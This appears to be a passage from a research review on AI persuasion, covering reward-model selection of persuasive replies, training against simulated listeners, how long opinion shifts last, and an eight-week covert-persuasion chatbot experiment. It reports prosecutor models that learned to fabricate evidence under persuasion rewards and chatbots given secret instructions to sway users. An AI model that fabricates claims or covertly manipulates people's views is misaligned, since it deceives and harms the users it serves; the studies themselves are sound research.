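Turn-by-turn ratings could be more useful to a persuader than to the listener, since they show which kinds of message fail. In 32 of Moore and colleagues' conversations, people changed their views less when GPT-5 relied more on authority, and the researchers found the same association in 750 debates from Salvi and colleagues' experiment. They call this finding exploratory, but a system with many thousands of such records could find similar patterns and act on them.

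### Training on what worked

Persuasion post-training means training a finished model further to make its replies more persuasive. The more successful version in the levers study worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people about political issues. Each listener had rated their opinion before and after, so every conversation came with a measured result.
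2. They trained a second copy of GPT-4o on these records. Given a conversation up to some point, it learned to predict how far the listener's opinion would move. Researchers call this a reward model.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored them all, and the software sent the listener the one with the highest score.

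The persuading model itself learns nothing here. All the knowledge about people is in the reward model, which acts as an editor.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much an editor like this can add. Suppose the possible replies differ in persuasive effect with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 2 points. Suppose also that the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, so it is a useful but unreliable judge. The expected gain over sending a random reply is

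gain = r × s × e

Here r is the correlation, s is the standard deviation, and e is how many standard deviations the best reply lies above the average. For 12 replies drawn from a bell curve, e is about 1.63. The gain is 0.5 × 2 × 1.63, or about 1.6 points.

Writing 20 replies instead of 12 raises e to only 1.87 and the gain to only 1.9 points. Better data can raise r, but even a perfect judge choosing among 12 replies would gain at most 3.3 points. If the replies are similar, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gain falls to 0.4 points, and a perfect judge would raise it to only 0.8.

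The measured gains were of a similar size:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best-scored reply, open Llama models | +2.32 |
| Choosing the best-scored reply, leading commercial models | +0.63 |
| Training on successful conversations, Llama models | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Telling the AI about the listener | +0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | +1.59 (estimate) |

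The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Anyone who can run a small model could do this, including people a commercial developer would refuse to serve, although they would first need the conversations to train the reward model.

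Commercial models gained much less, with no gain in one experiment and 0.80 points in the next. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from (a smaller s in the formula). They also think their figures are a lower limit, because all the replies at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. A reward model that could choose between a story and a list of statistics would have more varied options.

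The reward model led the Llama models to make about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. At the levers study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, this accounts for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model therefore seems to have learned something about people beyond a preference for more facts, though the study doesn't establish what. The share of accurate claims also fell by 2.2 percentage points.

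When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the model, prompt, training and personal information that looked most effective, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Among people who initially disagreed, it reached 26.5 points. These models are all old now, and an AI that already makes 37 claims in a conversation may have less room to improve.

### Imitation and preference

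Training on successful conversations made the Llama models 4.9 percentage points more accurate but not reliably more persuasive. Imitation also did badly in the Zurich team's Reddit experiment. A model that copies a successful conversation learns its wording but not the circumstances that may have helped it succeed, such as a listener who was already wavering.

Dalmiere and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in three stages and compared the texts it wrote after each one. The first stage used web pages about conspiracy theories, mainly to stop the model refusing requests. The second used arguments from Anthropic's 2024 experiment, whether or not they had persuaded anyone. The third used pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained the model to favor the one that had persuaded readers more. The 835 participants read either texts on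 ten political issues, written by one of these versions or by GPT-4, or a neutral text.

The second stage made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, a small to moderate effect. The third stage, the only one that used information about what had worked, added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. A model just trained on conspiracy websites has a lot to learn from ordinary arguments. The Llama models in the levers study had already been trained in conversation and were instructed to persuade, so they probably had less to learn. The third stage also reused the Anthropic arguments from the second. Single readers' reactions are noisy too, since a reader who moved two points more than another may simply have been easier to persuade.

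GPT-4's texts used each reader's personal details but had no more effect than the neutral text. This is another failure for personalisation, and a reason to be wary of the experiment, because GPT-4 did persuade people in many others. The researchers also hadn't registered their plan in advance, which they say was an oversight.

### Practising on simulated listeners

Training against a simulated listener costs much less than collecting 56,283 conversations with paid participants, and it can go on for as long as the owner likes. It can also change the persuading model itself, so each round of training starts from better replies and the limit calculated above no longer applies.

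Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models as prosecutors, using records of trials at London's Old Bailey. A larger model played a juror and, after each of three speeches, reported its probability of convicting. Training made each prosecutor more likely to write speeches like those that had raised this probability most. When the juror's starting probability was 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for one prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the other.

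The prosecutors also learned to invent evidence, going from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. After training, they also fabricated more in other tasks, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. Honest methods such as logical argument were also linked with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward depended only on that belief, so training did not favour honest methods over fabrication. The researchers got the best balance by combining clearer guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones.

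*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) estimates the simulated listener's state of mind after each turn, which gives the persuader more detailed feedback than a single result at the end. It uses the kind of turn-by-turn record that Moore and colleagues collected from people.

The weakness of all this work is its simulated listeners. Moore and colleagues tested such listeners with a "naive" persuader, which simply repeated that the statement was true or false. This was very effective on an ordinary language model playing the listener. On internet censorship, one such listener moved by 89 points after the bare assertion and by less than 1 point after GPT-5's arguments. The naive persuader ranked second of six. A model trained against this kind of listener might learn to repeat a claim instead of arguing for it.

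Moore and colleagues also built a more realistic simulated listener, which keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them after each message. The naive persuader came last against it. If simulations like this become accurate enough, a persuader could learn by practicing on them, without talking to anyone. So far, there is little evidence that this listener matches real people, and it predicted individuals' beliefs only slightly better than the simpler simulations did.

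### Whether anyone does this already

There seems to be no published account of a public chatbot that learns from its users' replies how to persuade people about politics. That is weak evidence that no such chatbot exists, because a company or campaign that had one would have little reason to describe it.

The closest documented case is in advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained on the past performance of Facebook advertisements. Advertisers often try several texts with the same picture, so Meta could see which text drew more clicks. It trained a reward model on pairs of these texts, then trained a language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week test in early 2024 with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks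 per view than those who had a version trained only to imitate good advertisements.

So learning from the public's reactions works outside the laboratory, at least on a simple measure like clicks. But clicks don't show whether people changed their minds. The model also wrote only suggestions, which advertisers could edit or ignore, and it never talked to the people who saw the ads.

A chatbot's owner would find it much harder to tell whether a political conversation persuaded the user, because users don't rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before they leave. They say "good point", change the subject or stop typing, and any of these could mean several things. Fundraisers and salespeople can count donations and orders, so if an AI does learn persuasion from live conversations, it seems more likely to do so first in fundraising and sales.

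A chatbot with memory stores notes about a user and adds them to its instructions in later conversations. The notes may help it persuade that user, but they don't change the model or help it persuade anyone else. Memory is therefore a form of personalisation, and the evidence above suggests its effect will be modest. However, those experiments gave the AI at most a page of facts, rather than months of someone's worries, plans and unfinished arguments.

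## How long a change of mind lasts

Researchers took almost all the measurements described so far within minutes of the conversation. To influence an election, a persuasive effect has to last until people vote. Durability is the share of the effect that remains when researchers ask people again later.

Suppose an AI talks with someone once a month and each conversation shifts their view by 10 points. If 40% of the shift survives until the next conversation, the total shift levels off at about 17 points (10 / (1 – 0.4)), and three months without a conversation would cut it to about 1. If 80% survives, it levels off at 50. Real conversations may not add up like this, but an effect that fades within weeks needs constant renewal, while one that lasts could accumulate.

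Few experiments have measured how long a change of mind lasts. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) complain in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most research in this field treats persuasion as a short-term change of attitude. The results of existing follow-ups differ a good deal.

### The expert study, months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the listeners from the expert study to a second survey. The 2,782 people who responded from Studies 1 to 3, a little over two-thirds of the total, again rated each policy they had discussed. The median gap between the conversation and the second survey was 10 months for Studies 1 and 2 and five months for Study 3.

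| | Effect straight after (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) | Margin of error | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | –1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

AI was still 1.5 points ahead, and the remaining human effect could be due to chance. This doesn't establish that the effects of AI's arguments fade less, because the margin of error also allows a remaining human effect as large as 1.9 points. That is about a quarter of the original human effect, so humans may have kept a larger share than AI did.

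For a campaign, the drop from 12.9 to 1.9 matters more than the comparison. A campaign that held its conversations ten months before an election would have to reach nearly seven times as many people to produce the same shift on polling day as one that held them the day before.

Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations about four and a half months after the conversations in Study 4, when listeners received a new £1 and could again give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude's lead over the canvassers, 14.7 pence the first time, was now 1.4 pence, with a margin of error from –2.2 to 5.0. This may matter little to a fundraiser, because a donor who signs up on the spot has already given.

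Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the four experiments but not the follow-up. They could therefore choose when to question participants again and what to report, though they reused the statistical models they had registered for the original results.

Dropout could also skew the results, because people who ignore a second survey may differ from those who answer it. Listeners who had talked with an AI returned at about the same rate as those who had talked with a human. The researchers also reweighted the answers, which generally means giving more weight to respondents who resemble the missing people, and calculated limits on how far uneven dropout could have distorted the comparison. AI's lead over humans held up in both checks. AI's remaining effect relative to the control group is less certain, because its lower limit of 0.4 points is close to zero.

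### One month after the levers study

The levers study followed up its first experiment after one month. By then, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained for participants' first conversation and 42% for their second.

If people kept losing about 60% of the remaining shift every month, only 0.01% would be left after ten months. The expert study found that 14% remained, and even the low end of its margin of error is about 3%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that opinions slip back quickly at first and more slowly afterwards.

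Perhaps everyone forgets most of the facts and remembers a few. Or perhaps most listeners return to their old view and a few change for good. If one listener in twenty kept a shift of 38 points and the rest kept none, the average would also be 1.9 points.

Some changes of mind last even on subjects where people have firm loyalties. Scientific American reports an experiment in which AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump to more than 2,000 Americans. The AI moved their preferences by only a couple of points, but many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

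### Conspiracy theories

The most striking claim that a change of mind lasts comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then received the participant's reasons and tried to talk the participant out of the belief in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group discussed a neutral topic with the AI. All participants knew they were talking with an AI.

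In the first experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points compared with the control group. Afterward, 27% of participants were below the middle of the scale, against 2% in the control group. Ratings taken 10 days and two months later showed no detectable change from those given right after the conversation. Over the two months, belief moved by an estimated 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

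About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Costello and colleagues still found an effect of 12.7 points when they assumed that all of these participants had gone back to their original belief. A second experiment produced an immediate effect of 12.3 points, but the two-month result comes from the first experiment, which had about 760 believers.

In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the published analysis and the paper's text applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating the corrected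 analysis when the notice appeared.

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who had reproduced the paper's results with students in two independent experiments. Those experiments are reassuring about the immediate effect, but the article mentions no two-month follow-up in them, so the claim that the effect did not fade still depends on the data under review.

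Among people who rated their theory as most important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points, less than half the average drop. Wardle and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that resistance was central among the most invested believers. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

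### Kidney sales and moral judgements

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, followed people for 18 weeks. Its first study asked 632 Americans whether it should be legal to buy and sell kidneys. A control group wrote a paragraph about their opinion. The rest spent about four minutes with GPT-3.5, now a very old model, which argued for legalisation by appealing to overall welfare, moral duty or emotion, or by telling a story.

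Sheen concludes that AI can change attitudes for months. At 18 weeks, people who had talked with the chatbot rated the idea 0.32 points higher on a nine-point scale than they had at the start. Compared with the control group, however, the change was statistically significant immediately after the conversation and one week later, but not at seven or 18 weeks.

By 18 weeks, only 350 people remained in the study. The gap between the groups was about 0.36 points, and Sheen's test implies a margin of error of roughly 0.5 points either way. The chatbot had initially moved people by just under 0.6 points, so the effect could have faded completely or not at all. Sheen also reports that only the stories were still effective at seven weeks, but this was one borderline result among four, and the four kinds of argument did not differ reliably from each other.

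Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that a chatbot's effects on moral judgments grew stronger over two weeks. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then discussed four of the scenarios with each person, arguing for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. Four other scenarios served as the control, with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

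After two weeks, 47 people returned. Their harsh ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 during the first session and were now 6.8. Among the 26 who also had lenient ratings, those ratings had risen from 3.2 to 4.4 and were now 4.7. The shifts lasted, but there is no good evidence that they grew, because neither later change was statistically significant.

The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the change the chatbot caused. When people rate something twice, extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion, and this chatbot always argued towards the middle. The control scenarios mixed high and low ratings, so their opposite drifts would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Participants' ratings of how severely each act deserved punishment changed inconsistently.

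### Why some effects last

Researchers use "durable" for different results. In the levers study, it means that some of the effect remained after a month, and in the conspiracy study, that the effect had not faded at all. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) describes an AI that reduced polarisation by 20 points, "with effects persisting for one month", which could mean that either some or all of the reduction remained.

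| Study | Subject | Views beforehand | Last follow-up | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral scenarios | Clearly harsh or lenient | 2 weeks | All |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, levers study | British political issues | Mixed | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory | Believers only | 2 months | All (data under review) |
| Sheen | Kidney sales | Mostly little thought | 18 weeks | Unclear |
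| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert study | Ten British policies | Mixed | 5–10 months | 14% |

The length of follow-up explains some of this, since it was far longer in the expert study than in the rest. It can't explain why the conspiracy effect was intact after two months, while the effect in the levers study had shrunk by about 60% after one month. Those two studies were otherwise fairly similar, as both used models of the GPT-4 generation and had conversations that lasted eight or nine minutes on average.

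The conspiracy believers apparently kept their new views, even though they had started with definite ones. This may be because someone with a settled belief often has particular reasons for it, which an AI can rebut. People who have hardly thought about a policy may say whatever comes to mind and give a different answer a month later. Sheen's thesis includes a small test of this idea. It predicted that opinions on free trade would be harder to change than opinions on kidney sales, because people would have thought more about trade. A second study, using GPT-4o, found no reliable difference between the two subjects, either immediately or after a week.

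A more promising explanation is that a conspiracy theory is a claim of fact, while a view on the pension age weighs costs against benefits. Someone who learns that their main evidence for a conspiracy theory was wrong only has to remember that, but a listener who forgets the 37 facts has lost the reason for changing sides on the pension age. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) fits this account. Its researchers gave Republicans a large amount of accurate information about elections, which durably raised their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free from widespread fraud. Earlier fact-based attempts had failed to shift that belief. The moral judgements fit less well, but two weeks is a short time.

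What people hear afterwards may also matter. British voters keep hearing both sides about immigration and pensions after talking to an AI, while a person who gives up a conspiracy theory will find that most news reports agree with the new view. The debunking may have lasted because what people heard later kept confirming it. In the later experiments by Costello and colleagues, where an AI talked people into conspiracy theories, one corrective conversation undid the effect. Researchers could test this explanation by having an AI persuade people of something false and then following them for two months, but leaving them uncorrected for that long would be hard to justify.

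Sheen favours a psychological explanation, that a new opinion lasts because conversation makes people think actively about the argument. In the second study, people who remembered the conversation more vividly a week later had changed their opinions slightly more (a correlation of 0.12). How accurately they remembered the argument made no difference, which is odd if thinking about it changed their minds. Participants in the levers study also had conversations, but most of their change of opinion had disappeared within a month. If active thinking explains the conspiracy result, the important part may be that the AI responded to the person's own evidence.

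### Politeness and consistency

As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, politeness towards researchers is unlikely to explain the 1.9 points that lasted. To answer politely after ten months, participants would have had to remember which side their partner had taken, and many had discussed several policies with different partners. The other 11 points, which faded, could have been either real persuasion or politeness.

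If the human persuaders had kept the same 14% of their effect as AI, about 1 point would have remained, too little for this follow-up to detect. So the disappearance of their effect doesn't rule out politeness as an explanation for AI's remaining effect, even though listeners had as much reason to be polite about the humans.

The conspiracy study would be stronger evidence that participants were not just being polite, if the corrected data confirm its result. Politeness should wear off as people forget the conversation, but belief did not recover at all. But participants rated the same theory before the conversation, straight afterwards, after 10 days and after two months. Someone who remembers answering 60 may answer 60 again just to be consistent. That is much less likely in the expert study, where the follow-up came five to ten months later. Future studies could check for this effect by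 contacting half the participants at both 10 days and two months, and the other half only at two months.

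## Trust and persuasion over repeated conversations

Harari expects a bot to gain influence as people get to know it. This would require that people trust an AI more as they use it, that trust makes them easier to persuade, and that the effects of successive conversations add up. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, someone may come to rely on a chatbot for recipes and train times but ignore its views on immigration.

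Researchers have tested persuasion over repeated conversations less than any other part of the argument. In nearly all the experiments described so far, listeners met each persuader only once. The few studies that followed people through repeated conversations mostly measured attitudes to a brand of lemonade, liking or trust.

### Whether trust grows with use

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and most other features of a commercial assistant. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used an AI could ask it to summarize their preferences and give the summary to the new chatbot. During the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average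 trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and ended higher than their trust in AI in general.

*Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) found no rise in trust over three weeks. In the study, 242 people in the Netherlands chatted with a recipe assistant on up to 15 weekdays. The assistant followed a script and was far simpler than a language model, but it stored information about people's diets and more of their preferences as the weeks passed. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 4.76 after one week, 4.74 after two and 4.81 after three.

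People who chatted more often did not come to trust the assistant more. This is weak evidence that chatting more has no effect on trust, because almost everyone chatted almost every day (an average of 4.7 days out of five). The first measurement was also on the fifth day, so the study could have missed a rise in trust during the first week.

Harari worries more about intimacy than about this kind of trust, and repeated conversations have a clearer effect on intimacy. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Every weekday, 2,028 British adults talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers set how friendly the model was by directly altering its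 internal activity. The five versions ranged from a cold, formal tool to a would-be friend that joked, simulated emotions and claimed experiences of its own. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

At first, people rated the friend-like versions 11 points more engaging than the tool-like ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because people found the friend-like versions less engaging than before and the tool-like ones more so.

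Attachment grew over the same month. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week with every version, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that people were about to lose daily access. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and the odds of this were twice as high as after a single conversation. Yet people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less.

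People became most attached to a moderately friendly version of Llama, and too much warmth put them off. The median model that companies released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's normal friendliness to that moderate level.

A person can become attached to a chatbot without being persuaded by its political arguments. Kirk and colleagues had some participants discuss British policy every day, but their results concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, not opinions on those policies.

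One of their findings is closer to persuasion. After a month, people who had talked with friend-like versions believed more strongly than the others that AI really is conscious, by 4.9 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later, so the change apparently took repeated conversations. But the model had behaved like a conscious being for four weeks without arguing that AI is conscious, and some people drew that conclusion themselves.

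Some evidence also supports Harari's claim that people disclose more as they go on talking. Participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average. In the first week, those who discussed emotional subjects were 4 points more comfortable than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 9 points. *Tailored to you* (2026), in which 992 people used either personalised or ordinary models, describes differences in advice-seeking and information-sharing after only five daily conversations. But the experiments on personalisation showed that an AI that knows more about someone is not necessarily much better at persuading them.

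### Four weekly arguments in Italy

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust and persuasion, which is necessary to test whether trust makes people easier to persuade. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four conversations, a week apart, with the same model about the same subject. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and one from the French company Mistral. The subjects were climate change, anxiety about mathematics, and health misinformation. The study produced 3,080 conversations of ten turns each.

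Before each chat, participants filled in questionnaires about their personality and their trust in language models. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 100 how strong they still found their original arguments, how far the conversation had changed their views, and how human the AI had seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's convictions largely held. Those who were highly convinced in the first week usually stayed so, and ratings typically moved by about 10 points from one week to the next. People reported more change when the researchers asked directly whether the conversation had changed their views. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of reported change. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted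 or fonder of hard thinking also tended to report more of it.

The paper's title goes well beyond this evidence. The experiment had no control group, so we don't know how the same ratings would have changed over four weeks of conversations about an unrelated topic. Participants reported how much their views had changed, but the researchers did not compare their stated positions before and after. People who trust AI may overestimate how much a conversation influenced them, and this is a real possibility here because the ratings of conviction hardly changed.

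The models were not instructed to persuade participants, and the setup was closer to a debating lesson than to a political campaign. They had a hidden instruction to point out any fallacies in the participant's first message. After that, their instructions were to keep replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. Short replies leave little room for facts, which seem to account for much of AI's persuasive effect. The website also offered participants ready-made challenges, such as "What you wrote is incorrect because…".

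Dropout is a further problem. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations and 770 passed the quality checks. People who found the AI irritating or untrustworthy in the first week had good reason not to return, so the 29% who remained may have been unusually patient with it. The researchers measured trust four times, so they could have tested whether it grew, but they treated it as a stable trait in their main statistical models.

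The Amsterdam experiment has a similar weakness. On three of the days, the assistant suggested a lemonade from a little-known brand, Belvoir, with the meal. The brand's average rating rose from 4.55 to 4.91 out of 7 over the three measurements, and people who trusted the assistant more liked the brand more. But a drink can become more appealing just because people keep seeing its name. Ischen and colleagues also asked about two brands the assistant never mentioned, and comparing all three would have helped to check this, but they analysed only Belvoir.

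The study tested whether a rise in someone's trust came before a rise in persuasion, and found this in one of four tests. People who trusted the assistant more than usual in the second week liked the brand more in the third. Trust in the first week did not predict liking for the brand in the second, and trust never predicted a later change in willingness to buy the lemonade.

### Advisers with a record

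All this evidence is correlational, and trusting people differ from suspicious ones in many ways. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead gave people reasons to trust or distrust an AI, then measured whether it could persuade them.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability. Each then had five short chats, one per question, with an adviser: GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. In the first four chats, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each chat, students saw the correct answer. The fifth chat covered a question the student had felt unsure about, and the adviser always argued against the student's answer.

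| Adviser's record over four chats | Students it won over in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

A good record therefore makes an AI more persuasive. But given how unsure the students were, about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance, so even an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row had some influence. Students with this adviser knew it was often wrong, and rated it almost equally likely that it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

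People gave the adviser most of this trust from the start. In the group where it was always right, it won 80% of its disagreements in the first chat and 95% in the fourth. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out relying on an AI and rely on it less when they see it fail. If so, months of good advice can add only a little trust. In their last experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans.

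The effect of the record depended on feedback. In the paper's headline figures, people who learned the correct answers followed a consistently right AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable advantage for either. (These percentages are lower than the first experiment's, probably because two of the later experiments ended with a question people had felt sure about.)

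People also became warier of AI in Liu and colleagues' quiz, where Claude's lead over paid human persuaders shrank from question to question. DeepSeek v3's lead started at about 7 points and fell by 0.8 points per question. The likely reason is that people noticed the AI arguing for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, how often they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. With human persuaders, the rate hardly changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. Stubbornness alone can't explain Claude's drop, since stubborn quiz takers would presumably have resisted the humans too.

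Claude's phrasing was also more repetitive than the humans' by another model's count, so quiz takers may have tired of its style. But that would not explain why the decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

The two studies differ in how well people could judge an adviser's accuracy from what they already knew. For each person's first four chats, Jones and colleagues picked two questions the person had answered confidently and correctly, and two they had answered confidently but wrongly. An adviser that is always right disputes the two wrong answers, and one that is always wrong disputes the two correct ones, so someone who never sees the solutions can't tell the two advisers apart by how often each one disagrees. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people working alone got about 70% of answers right. When an AI contradicted something people felt sure of, they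 were right more often than the AI, and some evidently noticed.

People get even less feedback in political debates than in quizzes, because they can't quickly find out whether, for example, raising the pension age was the right decision. A listener may catch a false statistic about their own town or trade, but otherwise an AI has few chances to build or damage a record of accuracy. The trust people bring to the first conversation probably matters more than anything they later learn about how accurate the AI is.

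### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues directly tested whether persuasion builds up in ordinary use. After the first four weeks on their platform, software divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The second group used the ordinary assistant. The third also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot during the final survey.

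Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 points for the single open conversation. On a 0 to 100 scale, these shifts are about 1 point and 12 points. The larger shift is close to the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for AI in Britain.

The effect showed no sign of growing. Participants answered one question about basic income every week, and the researchers could not distinguish the covert group's answers from the rest in any of the seven weekly surveys. Prior trust in the platform also made no clear difference. The views of people who had trusted it moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those of the others by 0.021, a gap that could easily be chance.

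This is good evidence about how a discreet chatbot performs, but it says less about repeated persuasion because participants encountered so little of it. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. Over eight weeks, participants had an average of two or three conversations that mentioned it. The sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

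Still, people who received more of these remarks were not persuaded more. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the effects were about the same in both groups.

The remarks may have faded too fast to accumulate. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 among those who had offered one in the previous seven days, and 0.034 in the whole sample. Velez and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. But if an effect mostly disappears within a week, little of it remains when the next remark comes three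 weeks later.

Obvious persuasion lasted longer. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with a version of the assistant that either praised social media or was balanced. The praise moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later.

The experiment also can't show whether familiarity made people easier to persuade, because they had the open conversation with a chatbot in the survey, not with the assistant they had used for three months. A separate test on strangers found larger effects for the two underlying models (0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in this experiment). The samples differ too much for a proper comparison, but nothing in these results suggests that long use of an assistant made people easier to persuade.

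### How much repetition could add

No experiment has given people a full persuasive conversation on the same issue month after month, so for now we can only estimate the cumulative effect by calculation. If each conversation adds *d* points and a share *r* of the total survives until the next, the total levels off at *d* / (1 – *r*).

Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 12.9 points immediately after a conversation with an AI and 1.9 points at a follow-up. Suppose the follow-up took place ten months later and the effect shrank by the same proportion every month. About 83% of the effect would then remain from one month to the next, because 0.826^10 ≈ 1.9 / 12.9. If each monthly conversation added another 12.9 points, the average listener would eventually move by 12.9 / (1 – 0.826), or about 74 points. Anyone who started above 26 and moved that far would pass 100, the top of the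 scale.

That total is not believable, partly because it assumes the effect fades steadily. In the levers study, only about 40% of the effect remained after the first month, not the assumed 83%. With *r* at 0.4, the same formula gives about 22 points. The ten-month interval is also doubtful, because some of the follow-ups came after only five months. If all of them had come that early, *r* would be 0.68 and the total 41 points.

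The formula still fails if opinions slip back quickly at first and then settle, because each conversation would then have a lasting effect. If that effect were a permanent 1.9 points, fifty conversations would add up to 95 points, which is just as absurd. The assumption that every conversation adds the same amount must therefore also be wrong.

Later conversations are likely to shift opinions less than the first. An AI that makes 37 factual claims about the pension age in January will have fewer new ones to make in February. The listeners who were easiest to persuade will already have changed their views. Those who started near the middle of the scale have less room to move further up it, and those who remain opposed may have heard the AI's best case and rejected it.

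One way to include this is to assume a limit on how far an AI's arguments could move the average listener on an issue. If that limit is 30 points, an invented figure, and each conversation covers the same fraction of the remaining distance, then a first shift of 12.9 points makes that fraction 43%. The total shift then levels off at 12.9 / (1 – 0.57*r*) points.

| Share surviving each month | Total if every conversation adds 12.9 points | Total with a limit of 30 points |
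|---|---|---|
| 83% (steady fading over ten months) | 74 | 24 |
| 68% (steady fading over five months) | 41 | 21 |
| 40% (roughly the levers study's result) | 22 | 17 |

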